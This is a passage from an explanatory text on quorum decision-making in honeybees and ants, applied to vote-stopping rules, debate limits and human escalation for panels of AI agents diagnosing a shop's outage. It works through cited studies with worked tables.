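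A honeybee scout could look for agreement among the dancers on the swarm or among the visitors at the nest box. Seeley and Visscher's fourth swarm helps to show which one scouts use, because it seriously considered only one box. Nearly every dance was for that box throughout, so scouts that responded to agreement among dancers should have piped without a break. Instead, piping began when about 20 bees were at the box and stopped when the number fell to about 10. This happened twice before the swarm left. The quorum therefore has to last, at least early in the preparations. It does not have to last until take-off, because the number at the box usually drops sharply just before the swarm leaves.

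The quorum represents more bees than are at the box at any one moment. Scouts spend most of their time at the swarm, so when 15 are at a box, about 150 are visiting it in total, as Seeley, Visscher and Passino explain in their American Scientist article.

Seeley and Visscher suggest two reasons why bees don't wait for the dancers to agree. To detect agreement, a scout would have to travel over the cluster, reading dances and keeping a tally. This becomes harder as the swarm grows, while the quorum at the nest site can stay fixed. Also, a single scout that danced vigorously for a poor site could hold up everyone else.

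A swarm that leaves before its dancers all agree risks splitting. Their third swarm took off when the last 20 minutes of dancing had favoured one box by 2,824 waggle runs to 360. The bees split around a building, and the larger part flew about 40 metres and stalled. The swarm gathered again and moved successfully just over an hour after the first attempt. One of Lindauer's swarms lost its queen in a similar split.

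Insects also adjust the quorum to their circumstances. Nigel Franks and colleagues reported in 2003 that rock ants lower the quorum in harsh conditions. In *Computational model of collective nest selection by ants with heterogeneous acceptance thresholds* (2015), Masuda, O'shea-Wheller and colleagues cite this as an example of ants putting speed first, at the risk of accepting a relatively poor nest.

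Seeley, Visscher and Passino tested the bees' quorum size using a mathematical model in which the researchers could change one behavior at a time. Low quorums gave quick but often inaccurate decisions, and high ones gave slower, more accurate decisions. A quorum of 15 to 20 bees balanced speed and accuracy well, and was close to the 10 to 20 they had seen in real swarms. They conclude that natural selection has tuned the quorum size, though a match with a model is indirect evidence.

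In the same model, swarms struggled to reach a quorum at any site when dances faded faster than they do in nature. When dances faded more slowly, several sites often reached a quorum and the decision split. Agents' decisions can split in the same way if a program keeps old endorsements. An agent that first blamed the release and then the database would count towards both, so both causes could reach a quorum even if it were set at more than half the group.

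### How steeply members respond to a crowd

An animal doesn't have to ignore a crowd of nine and obey a crowd of ten. Sumpter and Pratt (2009), in *Quorum responses and consensus decision making*, describe a quorum response as one in which the chance of joining in is a sharply non-linear function of the number already doing so. A common formula is

p = a + (1 − a) × nᵏ / (nᵏ + Tᵏ)

where p is the chance that an ant starts carrying, n is the number of nestmates already in the nest, and a is the chance that she would carry with nobody there. T is the threshold, at which the crowd has half its full effect, and k is the steepness. *Information Certainty Determines Social and Private Information Use in Ants* fitted an equation with these parameters to ants' choices between leading and carrying. *Parasite-infected sticklebacks increase the risk-taking behaviour of uninfected group members*, which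 applies the idea to fish, counts a response as a quorum response only if k is at least 2.

Suppose a is zero, and 12 ants are in a good nest and 6 in a poor one. The table shows, for each nest, the chance that an ant assessing it starts carrying.

| Threshold T | Steepness k | Good nest, 12 ants | Poor nest, 6 ants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 55% | 38% |
| 10 | 4 | 67% | 11% |
| 3 | 4 | over 99% | 94% |
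| 24 | 4 | 6% | 0.4% |

With a threshold of 10, raising the steepness from 1 to 4 turns a twofold lead in numbers into a sixfold difference in the chance of carrying, so the colony is much more likely to end up together in the good nest. With a threshold of 3, ants start carrying to both nests right away, which is fast but likely to split the colony. A threshold of 24 separates the nests most sharply, but an ant at the good nest would carry only 6 percent of the time, so the move would start slowly.

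A steep response amplifies whichever option gets ahead, even if it is the wrong one. The squared response kept *Lasius niger* foragers on the trail to poorer food in the same way. House-hunting ants have some protection because the ants in the crowd have been inside the nest and could have rejected it. The parameter a also matters, because at a value of 0.1, one ant in ten would start carrying to an empty nest on her own judgement.

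An ant colony can move together into the worse nest or split between two equally good ones, so cohesion and accuracy are different things. *The Necessity of Quorum Sensing in Consensus* (2021) points out that earlier work on quorums in ants generally treated them as the same. A designer who tests a quorum on AI agents should therefore record how often the group agrees separately from how often it is right.

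### What a larger quorum costs when support snowballs

*Polya's Bees* (Golman, Hagmann and Miller, 2015) reduces recruitment and quorum to draws from an urn of coloured balls. Choi and colleagues used a similar urn to model debate, but in this one better options gain support faster. The urn starts with one ball for each option, each a different colour. Each ball drawn goes back with v more of its colour, where v is the option's quality, and the first option to reach τ balls wins. Each ball stands for a scout, each draw for a scout's trip home, and each added ball for a recruit.

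If the game runs without limit, the best option eventually takes over almost the whole urn, but a real group has to stop sooner. For two options with qualities 2 and 1, the model gives these results, where one unit of time is the average gap between one scout's trips home.

| Quorum τ | Chance of choosing the worse option | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 33% | 0.7 |
| 5 | 29% | 1.0 |
| 11 | 21% | 1.6 |
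| 21 | 16% | 2.0 |
| 101 | 8% | 2.9 |

Raising the quorum from 21 to 101 halves the error and increases the decision time by less than half. Recruits bring in further recruits, so the last 80 supporters arrive almost as quickly as the first few. A colony with hundreds of scouts can therefore use a high quorum with little delay. The result is less useful to a team of ten agents, because it depends on the urn's unlimited supply of balls, and the team soon runs out of members to recruit.

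Golman and colleagues also ran 100,000 simulated decisions for each setting to see what else affects the best quorum. Adding options made mistakes more common, because more poor options could reach the quorum by luck. A group choosing among four options therefore needs a higher quorum than a group choosing between two to be equally accurate. Stronger recruitment reinforced whichever option the scouts found first, but it also saved enough time for the group to use a higher quorum, and on balance it improved decisions.

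Their model favors options that gain recruits steadily over those that gain them erratically, which a designer may not want. Suppose one option gains a single recruit on every trip, while another gains ten recruits on one trip in ten and none on the others. Both average one recruit per trip, but with a quorum of 11 the steady option wins 75 percent of the time. Its small early gains build on each other, while the erratic option's first success usually comes too late. This bias is probably useful to a colony, since one disastrous nest can wipe it out. It could be harmful for the shop, because the release looks mildly suspicious to every agent, while the evidence against the database may be decisive but visible only to the agent that opens one particular log. This is another reason to have agents list what they found before they vote.

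### Scouts with different standards

A colony can do some of this filtering before it uses a quorum. In *A Simple Threshold Rule Is Sufficient to Explain Sophisticated Collective Decision-Making*, Robinson, Franks and colleagues (2011) modelled scouts that never compare nests. Each scout has her own fixed standard, accepts the first nest that seems to meet it, and doesn't remember the nests she has rejected. The standards average 5, with a standard deviation of 1. The good nest has a quality of 6 and the poor one 4, but a scout's estimate on each visit has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. On average, a scout accepts the good nest on 76 percent of visits and the poor one on 24 percent.

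With these numbers, about 82 percent of scouts eventually settle on the good nest if each visit is equally likely to be to either nest. The figure would be 76 percent if all scouts had the same standard and the variation in standards were added to their errors instead. Variation in standards helps because a fussy scout keeps rejecting the poor nest however often she returns, whereas a scout who makes a fresh error on each visit has repeated chances to accept it by mistake. The drawback is that fussy scouts take longer to settle.

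The model's numbers are arbitrary, but its behaviour resembled that of real colonies. Robinson and colleagues also attached radio tags to every worker in six colonies and gave each colony a choice between one good nest and two poor ones. The results strongly suggested that individual ants don't pick the best nest by comparing them all, though they may still compare one nest with the next.

Masuda and colleagues modeled a colony with two kinds of ant, one that accepts either nest and one that accepts only the good nest. They proved that in an infinitely large colony, the good nest always has more ants than the poor one, even if ants visiting the poor nest count as its supporters. The good nest would therefore reach any quorum first. Mistakes occur only in finite colonies, where chance can put the poor nest ahead. In simulations with 100 ants, changing the quorum or the number of scouts traded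 speed against both accuracy and cohesion. In this model, a quorum mainly protects small groups, such as a team of ten agents, from bad luck.

The shop could give its agents different standards of evidence. Some could endorse a cause on circumstantial evidence, such as timing, while others would need a log entry that directly shows the fault. The shop would have to check that the agents apply these standards, since a model may not follow an instruction to be strict.

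### Nine agents and two options

For AI agents that answer separately, the effect of a quorum is a matter of arithmetic. Suppose nine independent agents choose between the release and the database, and each is right with probability 0.7. The chance that exactly x of them are right is

C(9, x) × 0.7ˣ × 0.3⁹⁻ˣ

where C(9, x) is the number of ways to pick x agents out of nine. Adding these terms from the quorum up to nine gives the chance that the right cause reaches the quorum. Swapping 0.7 and 0.3 gives the same for the wrong cause.

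| Quorum | Right cause | Wrong cause | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 90% | 10% | 0% |
| 6 | 73% | 2.5% | 25% |
| 7 | 46% | 0.4% | 53% |
| 8 | 20% | 0.04% | 80% |
| 9 | 4% | 0.002% | 96% |

A quorum of seven cuts wrong decisions from one in ten to about one in 230, but more than half the time it produces no decision. Requiring all nine agents to agree would leave the shop without an answer in 96 percent of outages.

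If the agents report one at a time, a program can stop as soon as either cause has five votes. This takes 6.9 votes on average and gives the same answer as hearing all nine. Stopping at a lead of three would be slightly better, with an error rate of 7.3 percent after an average of 6.4 votes. Unlike a program that sees every vote, insects can't easily use a lead, because a scout at one nest doesn't know how many scouts are at another. Golman and colleagues make the similar point that the most efficient rule for two options requires members to compare the options or to suppress support for the rival.

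Now suppose all nine agents make the same error on 10 percent of questions, perhaps because they all read the same misleading log. On the rest, as before, they are independent and each is right 70 percent of the time.

| Quorum | Right cause | Wrong cause | Undecided | Share of decisions that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 81% | 18.9% | 0% | 19% |
| 6 | 66% | 12.3% | 22% | 16% |
| 7 | 42% | 10.4% | 48% | 20% |
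| 8 | 18% | 10.0% | 72% | 36% |
| 9 | 4% | 10.0% | 86% | 73% |

No quorum brings wrong decisions below 10 percent, because the agents are unanimous whenever they share the error. A very high quorum makes the group's decisions less trustworthy by blocking most of the right answers, which rarely win every vote, while letting through every shared error. If a group's unanimous answers are often wrong, the designer should look for different evidence or different models, since raising the quorum can't help.

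Copying does similar damage. Suppose three of the nine agents check the logs and the other six copy the majority answer. At least eight agents will agree, so the group will always pass a quorum of 7. Yet it will be right only 78 percent of the time, the same as a majority of three. When at least eight of nine independent, equally accurate agents agree, they are wrong only about once in 450 times.

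The program should therefore count only agents that checked the evidence. The bees' quorum works this way, since a scout has to be at the nest site to be part of the crowd. If only three of nine agents have checked, the count can't exceed three however many agree, so a quorum of 7 would correctly delay the repair until at least four more had checked.

### When one mistake is worse than the other

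When a group chooses between two causes, it treats both mistakes alike. But many group decisions are about whether to do something, and the two possible mistakes can then differ greatly in how often they happen and how much harm they do. Marshall, Kurvers and colleagues (2019), in *Quorums enable optimal pooling of independent judgements in biological systems*, argue that Condorcet's theorem misses this because it assumes only one kind of error. When the model includes both false positives and false negatives, majority voting is often not the best rule, and a suitable quorum can replace it.

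For example, nine agents review a repair that another agent has written. Each approves 95 percent of sound repairs but also 40 percent of harmful ones, and half of all proposed repairs are harmful. An approval is 0.95/0.40, or about 2.4, times as likely if the repair is sound, while an objection is 0.60/0.05, or 12, times as likely if it is harmful. If h is the chance of approving a sound repair and f the chance of approving a harmful one, the evidence favours going ahead once the number of approvals x among N agents satisfies

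x > (N ln((1 − f)/(1 − h)) + ln R) / (ln(h/f) + ln((1 − f)/(1 − h)))

where R is the cost of applying a harmful repair divided by the cost of rejecting a sound one. If harmful repairs are more common than sound ones, R has to rise in proportion. With R = 1, the right-hand side is 6.7, so the best quorum is 7.

A simple majority would let through 27 percent of harmful repairs, even though the average agent is right more often than not about both harmful and sound repairs. A quorum of 7 lets through 2.5 percent of harmful repairs and rejects only 0.8 percent of sound ones. If letting through a harmful repair is 20 times as bad as rejecting a sound one, the best quorum rises to 8.

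Requiring seven approvals from nine agents is the same as letting a minority of three block the repair. *Collective Learning and Optimal Consensus Decisions in Social Animal Groups* gives the example of animals watching for predators, where a few frightened members may make the whole group flee because missing a predator is much worse than a false alarm. It also cites a result by Nitzan and Paroush that the best threshold depends on the size of the group and how reliable its members' information is. A quorum chosen for one team may therefore be wrong for a larger team or one that uses a newer model.

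### Setting the quorum by what the group can undo

The most important factor in the shop's case is whether anyone can reverse the repair. Suppose the nine independent agents, each with an accuracy of 0.7, call an engineer whenever they fail to reach the quorum. The engineer always finds the right cause but takes ten minutes, which costs $1,000 in lost sales. As before, undoing the release by mistake costs $2,000, while restoring last night's backup by mistake loses the day's orders, worth perhaps $50,000. The table gives the average cost of wrong repairs and calls to the engineer.

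| Quorum | Error costs $2,000 | Error costs $50,000 | Error costs $50,000, shared on a tenth of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $198 | $4,940 | $9,446 |
| 6 | $296 | $1,510 | $6,359 |
| 7 | $541 | $747 | $5,673 |
| 8 | $804 | $825 | $5,743 |
| 9 | $960 | $961 | $5,865 |
| Always call the engineer | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |

A simple majority is best for the repair the shop can undo, and a quorum of 7 is best for the one it can't. But the second result depends on the agents' errors being independent. If they share an error on a tenth of questions, every quorum costs more than five times as much as always calling the engineer. So even a unanimous group shouldn't take an irreversible action alone unless the designer has measured how often all its members are wrong together.

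One team can use several quorums in the same outage. Five agents might be enough to switch to a backup payment firm for a few minutes, while deleting or overwriting data would need approval from seven agents and a human. It also helps to split a large commitment into smaller ones that the shop can reverse. For example, raising the connection limit on one server first would show whether the database was the cause before the agents changed the others.

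The designer has to decide in advance what happens when the group misses its quorum, because this choice can cancel the quorum's effect. If a system requires seven matching votes from nine agents but accepts the majority when they fall short, its final answers will be the same as those of a majority vote, and the higher quorum will only add delay. The temptation to accept the majority is strongest during an outage, when every minute loses sales.

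Collecting nine more verdicts is better if they are independent of the first nine. With a quorum of 7, the group would need 2.1 rounds on average and be wrong 0.9 percent of the time. With a quorum of 6, it would need 1.3 rounds and be wrong 3.4 percent of the time. If each extra round takes a minute and costs $100, delays and errors together cost about $132 with a quorum of 7, $99 with a quorum of 6 and $198 with a simple majority of 5. The best quorum for the reversible repair therefore rises from 5 to 6, because missing it now adds a one-minute delay instead of a ten-minute one. Agents that reread the same logs would mostly repeat their first answers, so the second panel should start with logs that nobody has opened.

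## Stopping rules for AI votes and debates

A quorum sets the same standard for every question, easy or hard. Many systems built on language models instead check after each vote or round of debate whether they can stop. The rule of stopping when one answer leads by k votes works this way, but to choose k the designer has to know how often the agents are right. The rules in this section don't need that figure. Some use only the votes, and others learn from past cases with known answers.

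### Stopping a vote early

In self-consistency, a program puts one question to a model many times, often 40, and takes the most common answer. On easy questions most of those samples are wasted. Aggarwal, Madaan and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Sample Step by Step*, proposed an early remedy called Adaptive-Consistency. After each sample, the program takes the counts v₁ and v₂ of the two most common answers and works out how likely it is that the leader really is the more common of the two. It starts by treating every possible split between them as equally plausible, which gives

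confidence = (C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, v₁)) / 2ᵐ, with m = v₁ + v₂ + 1

This is the chance that m tosses of a fair coin produce at most v₁ heads. The program stops when the confidence passes a threshold, usually 0.95, or the number of samples reaches a maximum. Researchers call this the Beta test, after the probability distribution it uses. With GPT-3.5, the test used 10 samples per question on average instead of 40, and accuracy fell from 76.4 to 76.2 percent.

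With a threshold of 0.95, the program can pick the less common answer more than 5 percent of the time, because four identical votes are enough to stop it. If a model gives one answer 51 percent of the time and another 49 percent, its first four votes all go to the less common answer in 5.8 percent of cases, and the program has many more chances to stop on that answer later.

Cordero-Encinar and Duncan (2025), in *Certified Self-Consistency*, offer a rule that allows for these repeated checks, the martingale majority certificate. It works like a series of bets. The program starts with a stake of 1 and, before each vote, bets that the current leader will get it ahead of the runner-up. If the leader is no more common than its rival, the bets are fair at best, and the chance that the stake ever grows to 1/ε is at most ε. The program can therefore check after every vote and stop when the stake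 reaches 20, with at most a 5 percent risk of certifying the wrong leader. In one simple version, the stake after s winning bets and f losing ones is

stake = 2^(s + f + 1) × ∫ θˢ(1 − θ)ᶠ dθ, with θ running from ½ to 1

A second series of bets, on the leader against all the other answers combined, must also reach 1/ε. With only two answers, the first series is harder to win.

Suppose the shop's agents vote A A B A A and then vote A every time after that, where A is the database and B is the release. The program breaks the initial tie in favour of A.

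| Votes so far | A | B | Beta test's confidence | Certificate's stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 75% | 1.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 88% | 2.3 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 69% | 0.9 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 81% | 1.3 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 89% | 1.9 |
| 6 | 5 | 1 | 94% | 2.9 |
| 7 | 6 | 1 | 96% | 4.4 |
| 10 | 9 | 1 | 99% | 18.5 |
| 11 | 10 | 1 | 99.7% | 30.9 |

A rule that stops at a lead of 3 would act after the fifth vote. The Beta test stops after the seventh, and the certificate after the eleventh.

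The certificate becomes expensive when the vote is close. Cordero-Encinar and Duncan estimate the number of votes it needs as roughly

2(p₁ + p₂) / (p₁ − p₂)² × ln(1/ε)

where p₁ and p₂ are the true shares of the top two answers. With a 60–40 split and ε = 0.05, that is about 150 votes. Stopping at a lead of 8 would bring the error below 4 percent after only 37 votes on average, but the designer would have to know about the 60–40 split beforehand. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, with at most 50 samples each and ε = 0.1, the certificate used 39 samples on average and scored 61.8 percent, compared with 62.2 percent for all 50.

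Some guarantees require even more samples. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) derives a certified rule that can't stop before 53 unanimous samples at the 5 percent level. The experiments allowed only 20 samples per question, so the rule would never have stopped early. The martingale certificate can stop after seven unanimous votes, which suggests that much of the gap comes from the mathematics behind the rule.

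Open-ended questions add another difficulty, because the most common answer may be one that no sample has produced yet. Ota, Iwase and colleagues (2026), in *CITE*, handle this by naming a candidate answer in advance and stopping only when two conditions hold. The candidate must be clearly ahead of the runner-up, and its share must be clearly larger than the share that any unseen answer could still have. After t samples, that largest possible share is the smallest u for which

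(1 − u)ᵗ / u ≤ ε/3

With ε = 0.05 and 20 samples, u is about 24 percent. If the shop's agents wrote down causes in their own words instead of choosing from three, a fairly common diagnosis could still be missing from even 20 reports.

A designer who already has a panel of fixed size can aim for something easier, which is to predict how the whole panel would vote. Kalman and Moscovich (2026), in *Optimal Sequential Testing for Binary Ensemble Classifiers*, do this for random forests. Their program consults the trees in random order and stops when the rest are unlikely to change the majority. The extra error is easy to limit, because

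error with early stopping ≤ error of the full vote + rate of disagreement with the full vote

On most datasets, the stopping rules used votes from at most a quarter of the decision trees, and the result differed from the full forest's only 0.1 percent of the time. The method doesn't require the trees to make independent errors, which makes it attractive for language models, but it works only for questions with two possible answers.

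Comparing answers reached by different methods can settle a question with fewer samples. Saparkhan, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consistency from Only Two Samples*, had models solve each problem once in ordinary language and once by writing a program, and stopped if the two answers matched. Sampling stopped after two samples on 78.6 percent of problems. The shop could stop when an agent that reads the logs and an agent that runs a test on the database reach the same diagnosis, provided the two methods fail in different ways.

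### A certified majority can still be wrong

All these rules concern the answer that the agents would give most often if they kept voting. They don't test whether that answer is right, as Ota and colleagues say of their certificate. Saparkhan and colleagues count an early answer as "safe" if it is correct or if the full vote would have been wrong too. More than 99 percent of their matching answers were safe by that standard, but the share that were correct could be lower.

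A group that is consistently wrong can get its certificate after fewer votes than a group that is right by a narrow majority. If a misleading log makes the shop's agents blame the release nine times in ten, the formula above gives about nine votes, compared with 150 if they correctly name the database six times in ten.

Close votes are still useful as a warning. Cordero-Encinar and Duncan found that models' answers varied more on problems that people had rated harder, although the models never saw the ratings. A vote that does not settle is therefore a good reason to look for more evidence, but quick agreement is a less reliable sign that the answer is right.

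Correlation also limits what a certificate covers. Agbeyegbe and Agbeyegbe (2026), in *Realized versus Population Reliability*, consider samples that all continue from the same opening piece of reasoning. In that case, the certificate holds only for that opening. If all ten of the shop's agents work from one summary of the logs, a hundred more votes will show more precisely what agents conclude from that summary, but another summary might have led them to a different conclusion.

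The same problem arises when a designer uses certificates for single questions to judge a whole system. Agbeyegbe and Agbeyegbe tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on problems from AIME, a mathematics competition. On average, the model's most frequent answer made up less than half of the samples, yet 24 percent of the problems received a certificate at the 5 percent level. Those certificates may be sound for their own problems, but they don't show that the model usually settles on one answer. With a fixed sampling budget, the best way to test that is to take one sample from each of many problems.

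### A rule that can refuse to answer

When the votes stay close, the rules described so far either keep sampling or choose the current leader. *BARS* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds the option of refusing to answer. The designer sets a maximum number of samples, a target error rate p* and the smallest gap between the top two answers that counts as clear.

After each sample, BARS estimates the gap between the top two shares, p₁ − p₂, and subtracts a margin for chance. In the version meant for everyday use, the margin after t samples is

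2√((p₁ + p₂ − (p₁ − p₂)²) / t)

After the votes A, A, B, A, A, the gap is 0.6 and the margin is 0.72, so the program keeps sampling. If every later vote is for A and the smallest clear gap is 0.3, the gap passes the test at the ninth vote. The program then waits for a run of identical answers, whose length it calculates from p*, and returns the majority answer from all the votes.

If no clear gap appears by a set point, the program works out whether the remaining N samples could settle the matter. It uses the condition

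(K − 1)e^(−Nd²/2) ≤ p*

where K is the number of different answers seen and d is the estimated gap less the margin, or zero if that is negative. If the condition holds, the program spends the rest of its budget and takes the majority. Otherwise it refuses. A small budget rarely passes this test. With two answers, ten samples left and p* = 0.02, d would have to be at least 0.88.

A certified version uses wider margins and more cautious run lengths, and Liu and colleagues prove limits on how often it answers wrongly. In simulations where the top answer led by 80 percentage points, it used 997 samples on average, while the everyday version used 14. With a lead of 40 points and a budget of 1,000 samples, the certified version gave no answer 97 percent of the time. The everyday version, which has no such proof, answered every time after about 40 samples and made no errors.

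Liu and colleagues also tested the everyday version on a small Qwen model, using 80 school mathematics problems and 80 competition problems. The table compares it with the martingale certificate and with a simpler rule, early-stopping self-consistency, which stops when the answers in a short window all agree.

| Rule | School: answered | School: accuracy | School: samples | Competition: answered | Competition: accuracy | Competition: samples |
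|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote of all 16 samples | 100% | 88.8% | 16.0 | 100% | 73.8% | 16.0 |
| Window of three | 100% | 88.8% | 4.3 | 100% | 73.8% | 6.0 |
| Martingale certificate | 100% | 88.8% | 15.8 | 100% | 73.8% | 15.8 |
| BARS | 81.2% | 93.8% | 6.2 | 50.0% | 82.5% | 7.8 |

Accuracy here covers only the problems that each rule answered. The window suits a designer who just wants to save samples, because it matched the full vote with about a third of the samples. BARS was more accurate, but the majority answer would have been right on most of the problems it declined (10 of 15 school problems and 26 of 40 competition problems). With so few problems, the improvement in accuracy could also be due to chance.

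### Stopping a debate at unanimity or stability

Votes in a debate aren't independent samples, so the certificates above don't apply to them. The simplest rule stops a debate when all the agents' latest answers are the same. If the agents still disagree at the last permitted round, the system usually takes the majority answer. The rule is quick but comes with no guarantee. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *From Debate to Decision*, applied it to exam questions in eight subjects, and debates that reached agreement did so in the first or second round on average. Among debates that stopped before the last round, the agreed answer was right 94.9 percent of the time in mathematics and 67.9 percent in law.

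A stability rule stops when answers no longer change much from one round to the next. Hu and colleagues proposed one in 2025 for panels of models that grade other models' work. Such a rule saves rounds when agents reach a lasting split, because a unanimity rule would keep them talking until the round limit. But as Wang and colleagues point out, stability doesn't show that an answer is correct, and answers also stabilize when agents merely follow a majority.

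Medina (2026), in *Adaptive Consensus in LLM Ensembles via Sequential Evidence Accumulation*, instead requires agreement to build up over several rounds. The system, called DASE, uses five agents that answer separately in the first round and afterwards see only a brief list of the leading answers. A marker starts at 0 on a line that runs from −W to W. After each round, the program gives the evidence for a consensus a score g between 0 and 1. With W = 4, Medina's formulas amount to moving the marker one step to the right if

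g > 0.5 − 0.01x

where x is its current position, and one step to the left otherwise. If the marker reaches the right-hand end, the system returns the current leading answer. If it reaches the left-hand end, the system falls back on the most frequent answer from all the rounds and flags the question for review. This resembles stopping at a lead of four, except that it counts rounds instead of votes.

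Medina tested DASE on GPQA-Extended, a set of 546 graduate-level science questions with four options each. The system treated the 380 answers from the right-hand end as a true consensus, and 81.1 percent of them were correct. The agents' first-round consensus on the same questions had scored 73.2 percent, so later rounds improved those answers by about eight points. Of the 142 fallback answers, 41.5 percent were correct. The remaining 24 questions reached neither end and also went to review.

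Asking a single model how confident it is may sort answers about as well as DASE, with less computation. On competition mathematics, with larger models, DASE's two groups of answers were 98.3 and 72.8 percent correct. When Medina asked one strong model, Claude Opus 4.6, for its confidence, its more confident answers were 97.0 percent correct and its less confident ones 71.3 percent. But the two methods put 37 percent of the problems in different groups, so using both would give a designer more information than either alone.

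### Deciding when to act on a consensus

Wang and colleagues propose Conformal Social Choice, which leaves the debate as it is and adds a check on whether to act on the result. Three models (Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 32B) debated for four rounds. Each agent gave a probability for every option instead of only naming its favourite, and the system averaged the three sets of probabilities.

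The check needs a set of old questions with known answers, and works as follows.

1. Run the debate on each old question and note the average probability p that the agents gave to the correct answer after a chosen round.
2. Give the question a score of 1 − p, so that a high score means the agents thought the correct answer unlikely.
3. Sort the n scores from lowest to highest and take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. This is the threshold q, and α is the share of questions on which the designer will tolerate losing the correct answer.
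4. On a new question, keep every option whose average probability is at least 1 − q.
5. Act if exactly one option remains. If several remain, send them to a human as a shortlist. If none remains, ask for a full review.

Suppose the shop has 99 old outages and sets α at 0.05. The threshold is the 95th lowest score. If that score is 0.80, the system keeps every cause with an average probability of at least 0.20. In a new outage, the three agents assign probabilities of 0.75, 0.70 and 0.65 to the release, and 0.20, 0.25 and 0.27 to the database. All three agents rate the release as the most likely cause, so under a unanimity rule the system would undo it. But the averages are 0.70 for the release and 0.24 for the database, so both stay on the list and the system calls an engineer.

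The method works because, if the new outage is of the same kind as the old ones, its score is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 positions when ranked with theirs. It therefore has a 95 percent chance of being among the lowest 95, which keeps the correct cause on the list. This holds even if the agents' stated probabilities are badly inaccurate, though inaccurate probabilities make the lists longer. The 95 percent figure doesn't mean the system is right 95 percent of the time when only one option remains.

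The test used 4,158 exam questions with ten options each. The three agents initially disagreed on 1,963 of them, and 469 of those debates (23.9 percent) ended with all three agreeing on a wrong answer. Another 117 questions that began with agreement ended in a wrong consensus, for a total of 586. With α at 0.05, the check left more than one option on 81.9 percent of those 586, so the system would have referred them to a human instead of acting.

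Escalation also delayed many correct answers. The check flagged 31.9 percent of the 3,434 questions on which the agents reached a correct consensus. For every wrong consensus it caught, it delayed about 2.3 correct ones. These figures varied widely between subjects.

| Subject | Wrong consensus | Share escalated | Correct consensus | Share escalated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 162 | 97.5% | 344 | 95.9% |
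| Engineering | 83 | 88.0% | 375 | 41.1% |
| Chemistry | 63 | 82.5% | 494 | 18.8% |
| Physics | 58 | 70.7% | 570 | 8.4% |
| Mathematics | 35 | 11.4% | 631 | 0.6% |
| All eight subjects | 586 | 81.9% | 3,434 | 31.9% |

In law, the agents often gave the correct answer almost no probability. To keep the correct answer on its list 95 percent of the time, the system had to retain every option with an average probability of at least about 0.3 percent, which left seven of the ten options on a typical question. With so many options left, it escalated nearly every question, and so caught nearly every wrong consensus. In mathematics, the agents were right so often that the system could meet its target while missing most of their few errors. The check was most useful in subjects between these extremes, such as chemistry and physics.

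Whether the check is worth its delay depends on how much an error costs compared with calling a human. Across all eight subjects, the check would escalate about 1,575 of the 4,020 unanimous answers and let 106 wrong ones through. If the human is always right, the check is the cheapest option when an error costs between about 3.3 and 23 times as much as an escalation. It is cheaper to act on every consensus when errors cost less than that, and to escalate everything when they cost more. If outages behaved like these exam questions, both of the shop's repairs would fall outside this range. An engineer costs $1,000, so the shop should act on a consensus when a mistake costs $2,000 and always call the engineer when it costs $50,000.

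Wang and colleagues acknowledge two limits. First, the guarantee applies only to a round that the designer fixes in advance. A system that checks after every round and acts the first time one option remains has several chances to drop the correct answer, much as the Beta test has several chances to stop early. With a 5 percent risk in each of four rounds, the total risk could be as high as 20 percent. A designer could set α at 1.25 percent for each round to keep the total within 5 percent, but the system would then escalate more questions.

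In their tests, acting as soon as the system reached a single option improved accuracy. On law questions, its answers before the last round were right 90.0 percent of the time, 22.1 percentage points higher than under the unanimity rule. But by the end of the debate it had reached a single option on only 6.2 percent of these questions. The improvement came from choosing which questions to answer, not from better reasoning by the agents.

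The second limit is that much simpler rules caught almost as many errors. Escalating to a human whenever the top option's average probability was below 0.95 caught 79.4 percent of wrong consensus and held up 26.8 percent of correct consensus. This rule caught slightly fewer errors than the more elaborate method but caused noticeably fewer delays. The more elaborate method adds the guarantee and a shortlist for the human. A team with few past outages to learn from would lose little by starting with a simple threshold.

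### When a debate runs on

The evidence is mixed on whether allowing more rounds helps when the agents still disagree. In Medina's experiments, accuracy peaked at about 30 model calls, or six rounds of five agents, whenever the agents read each other's work. On the science questions, the accuracy of a conventional debate peaked at 69.4 percent and had fallen to 67.8 percent by 60 calls, while independent votes kept improving up to 70 calls. Medina noticed this pattern only after the experiments and presents it as a hypothesis to test.

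*The Cost of Consensus* shows in more detail how correct answers get lost. In debates between ten copies of a Qwen model, at least one agent had the right answer on 66.3 percent of questions after the second round but on 64.5 percent after the third. The loss was greater with a Ministral model on hard arithmetic. Its agents failed on 100 problems in debate that they solved when each corrected its own work separately. On 56 of these, most agents had been right in the first round of debate.

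Other studies found a plateau instead of a fall. In a trial with 50 graduate-level science questions, *When Order Matters* (2026) found that most of the gains came by the fourth round, with little change afterwards. *M3MAD-Bench* (2026) reports that accuracy levelled off or fluctuated, with a slight decline on competition mathematics. Raising the number of agents from two to six worked better there, improving accuracy from 53.4 to 56.6 percent.

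Other evidence suggests that more rounds can help. In *WISE* (2025), where agents solved puzzles with pictures, average accuracy rose with every round. *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (2025) describes complex tasks where several rounds improved performance and simple ones where performance peaked after one or two. It also notes that many studies stop at three or four rounds, so a later decline could easily go unnoticed.

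These results suggest that most of the benefit of debate comes early, while agreement can keep getting weaker as evidence in later rounds. They don't establish that long debates generally lower accuracy. *Who Convinced Whom?* followed three models through twelve rounds on questions they initially disagreed on, and found that the three were equivalent to fewer and fewer independent voters as the debate went on.

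For the shop, a limit of two or three rounds seems sensible, since every round costs $100 in lost sales.

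## Using cross-inhibition to settle close contests

A debate can reach its last round with the agents still split evenly between two answers. Extra rounds won't help if both sides gain supporters at the same rate. Honeybee swarms face this problem when their scouts find two equally good cavities. They break the tie partly through cross-inhibition, in which scouts that support one site make scouts dancing for the other stop.

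### Who stops whom in a honeybee swarm

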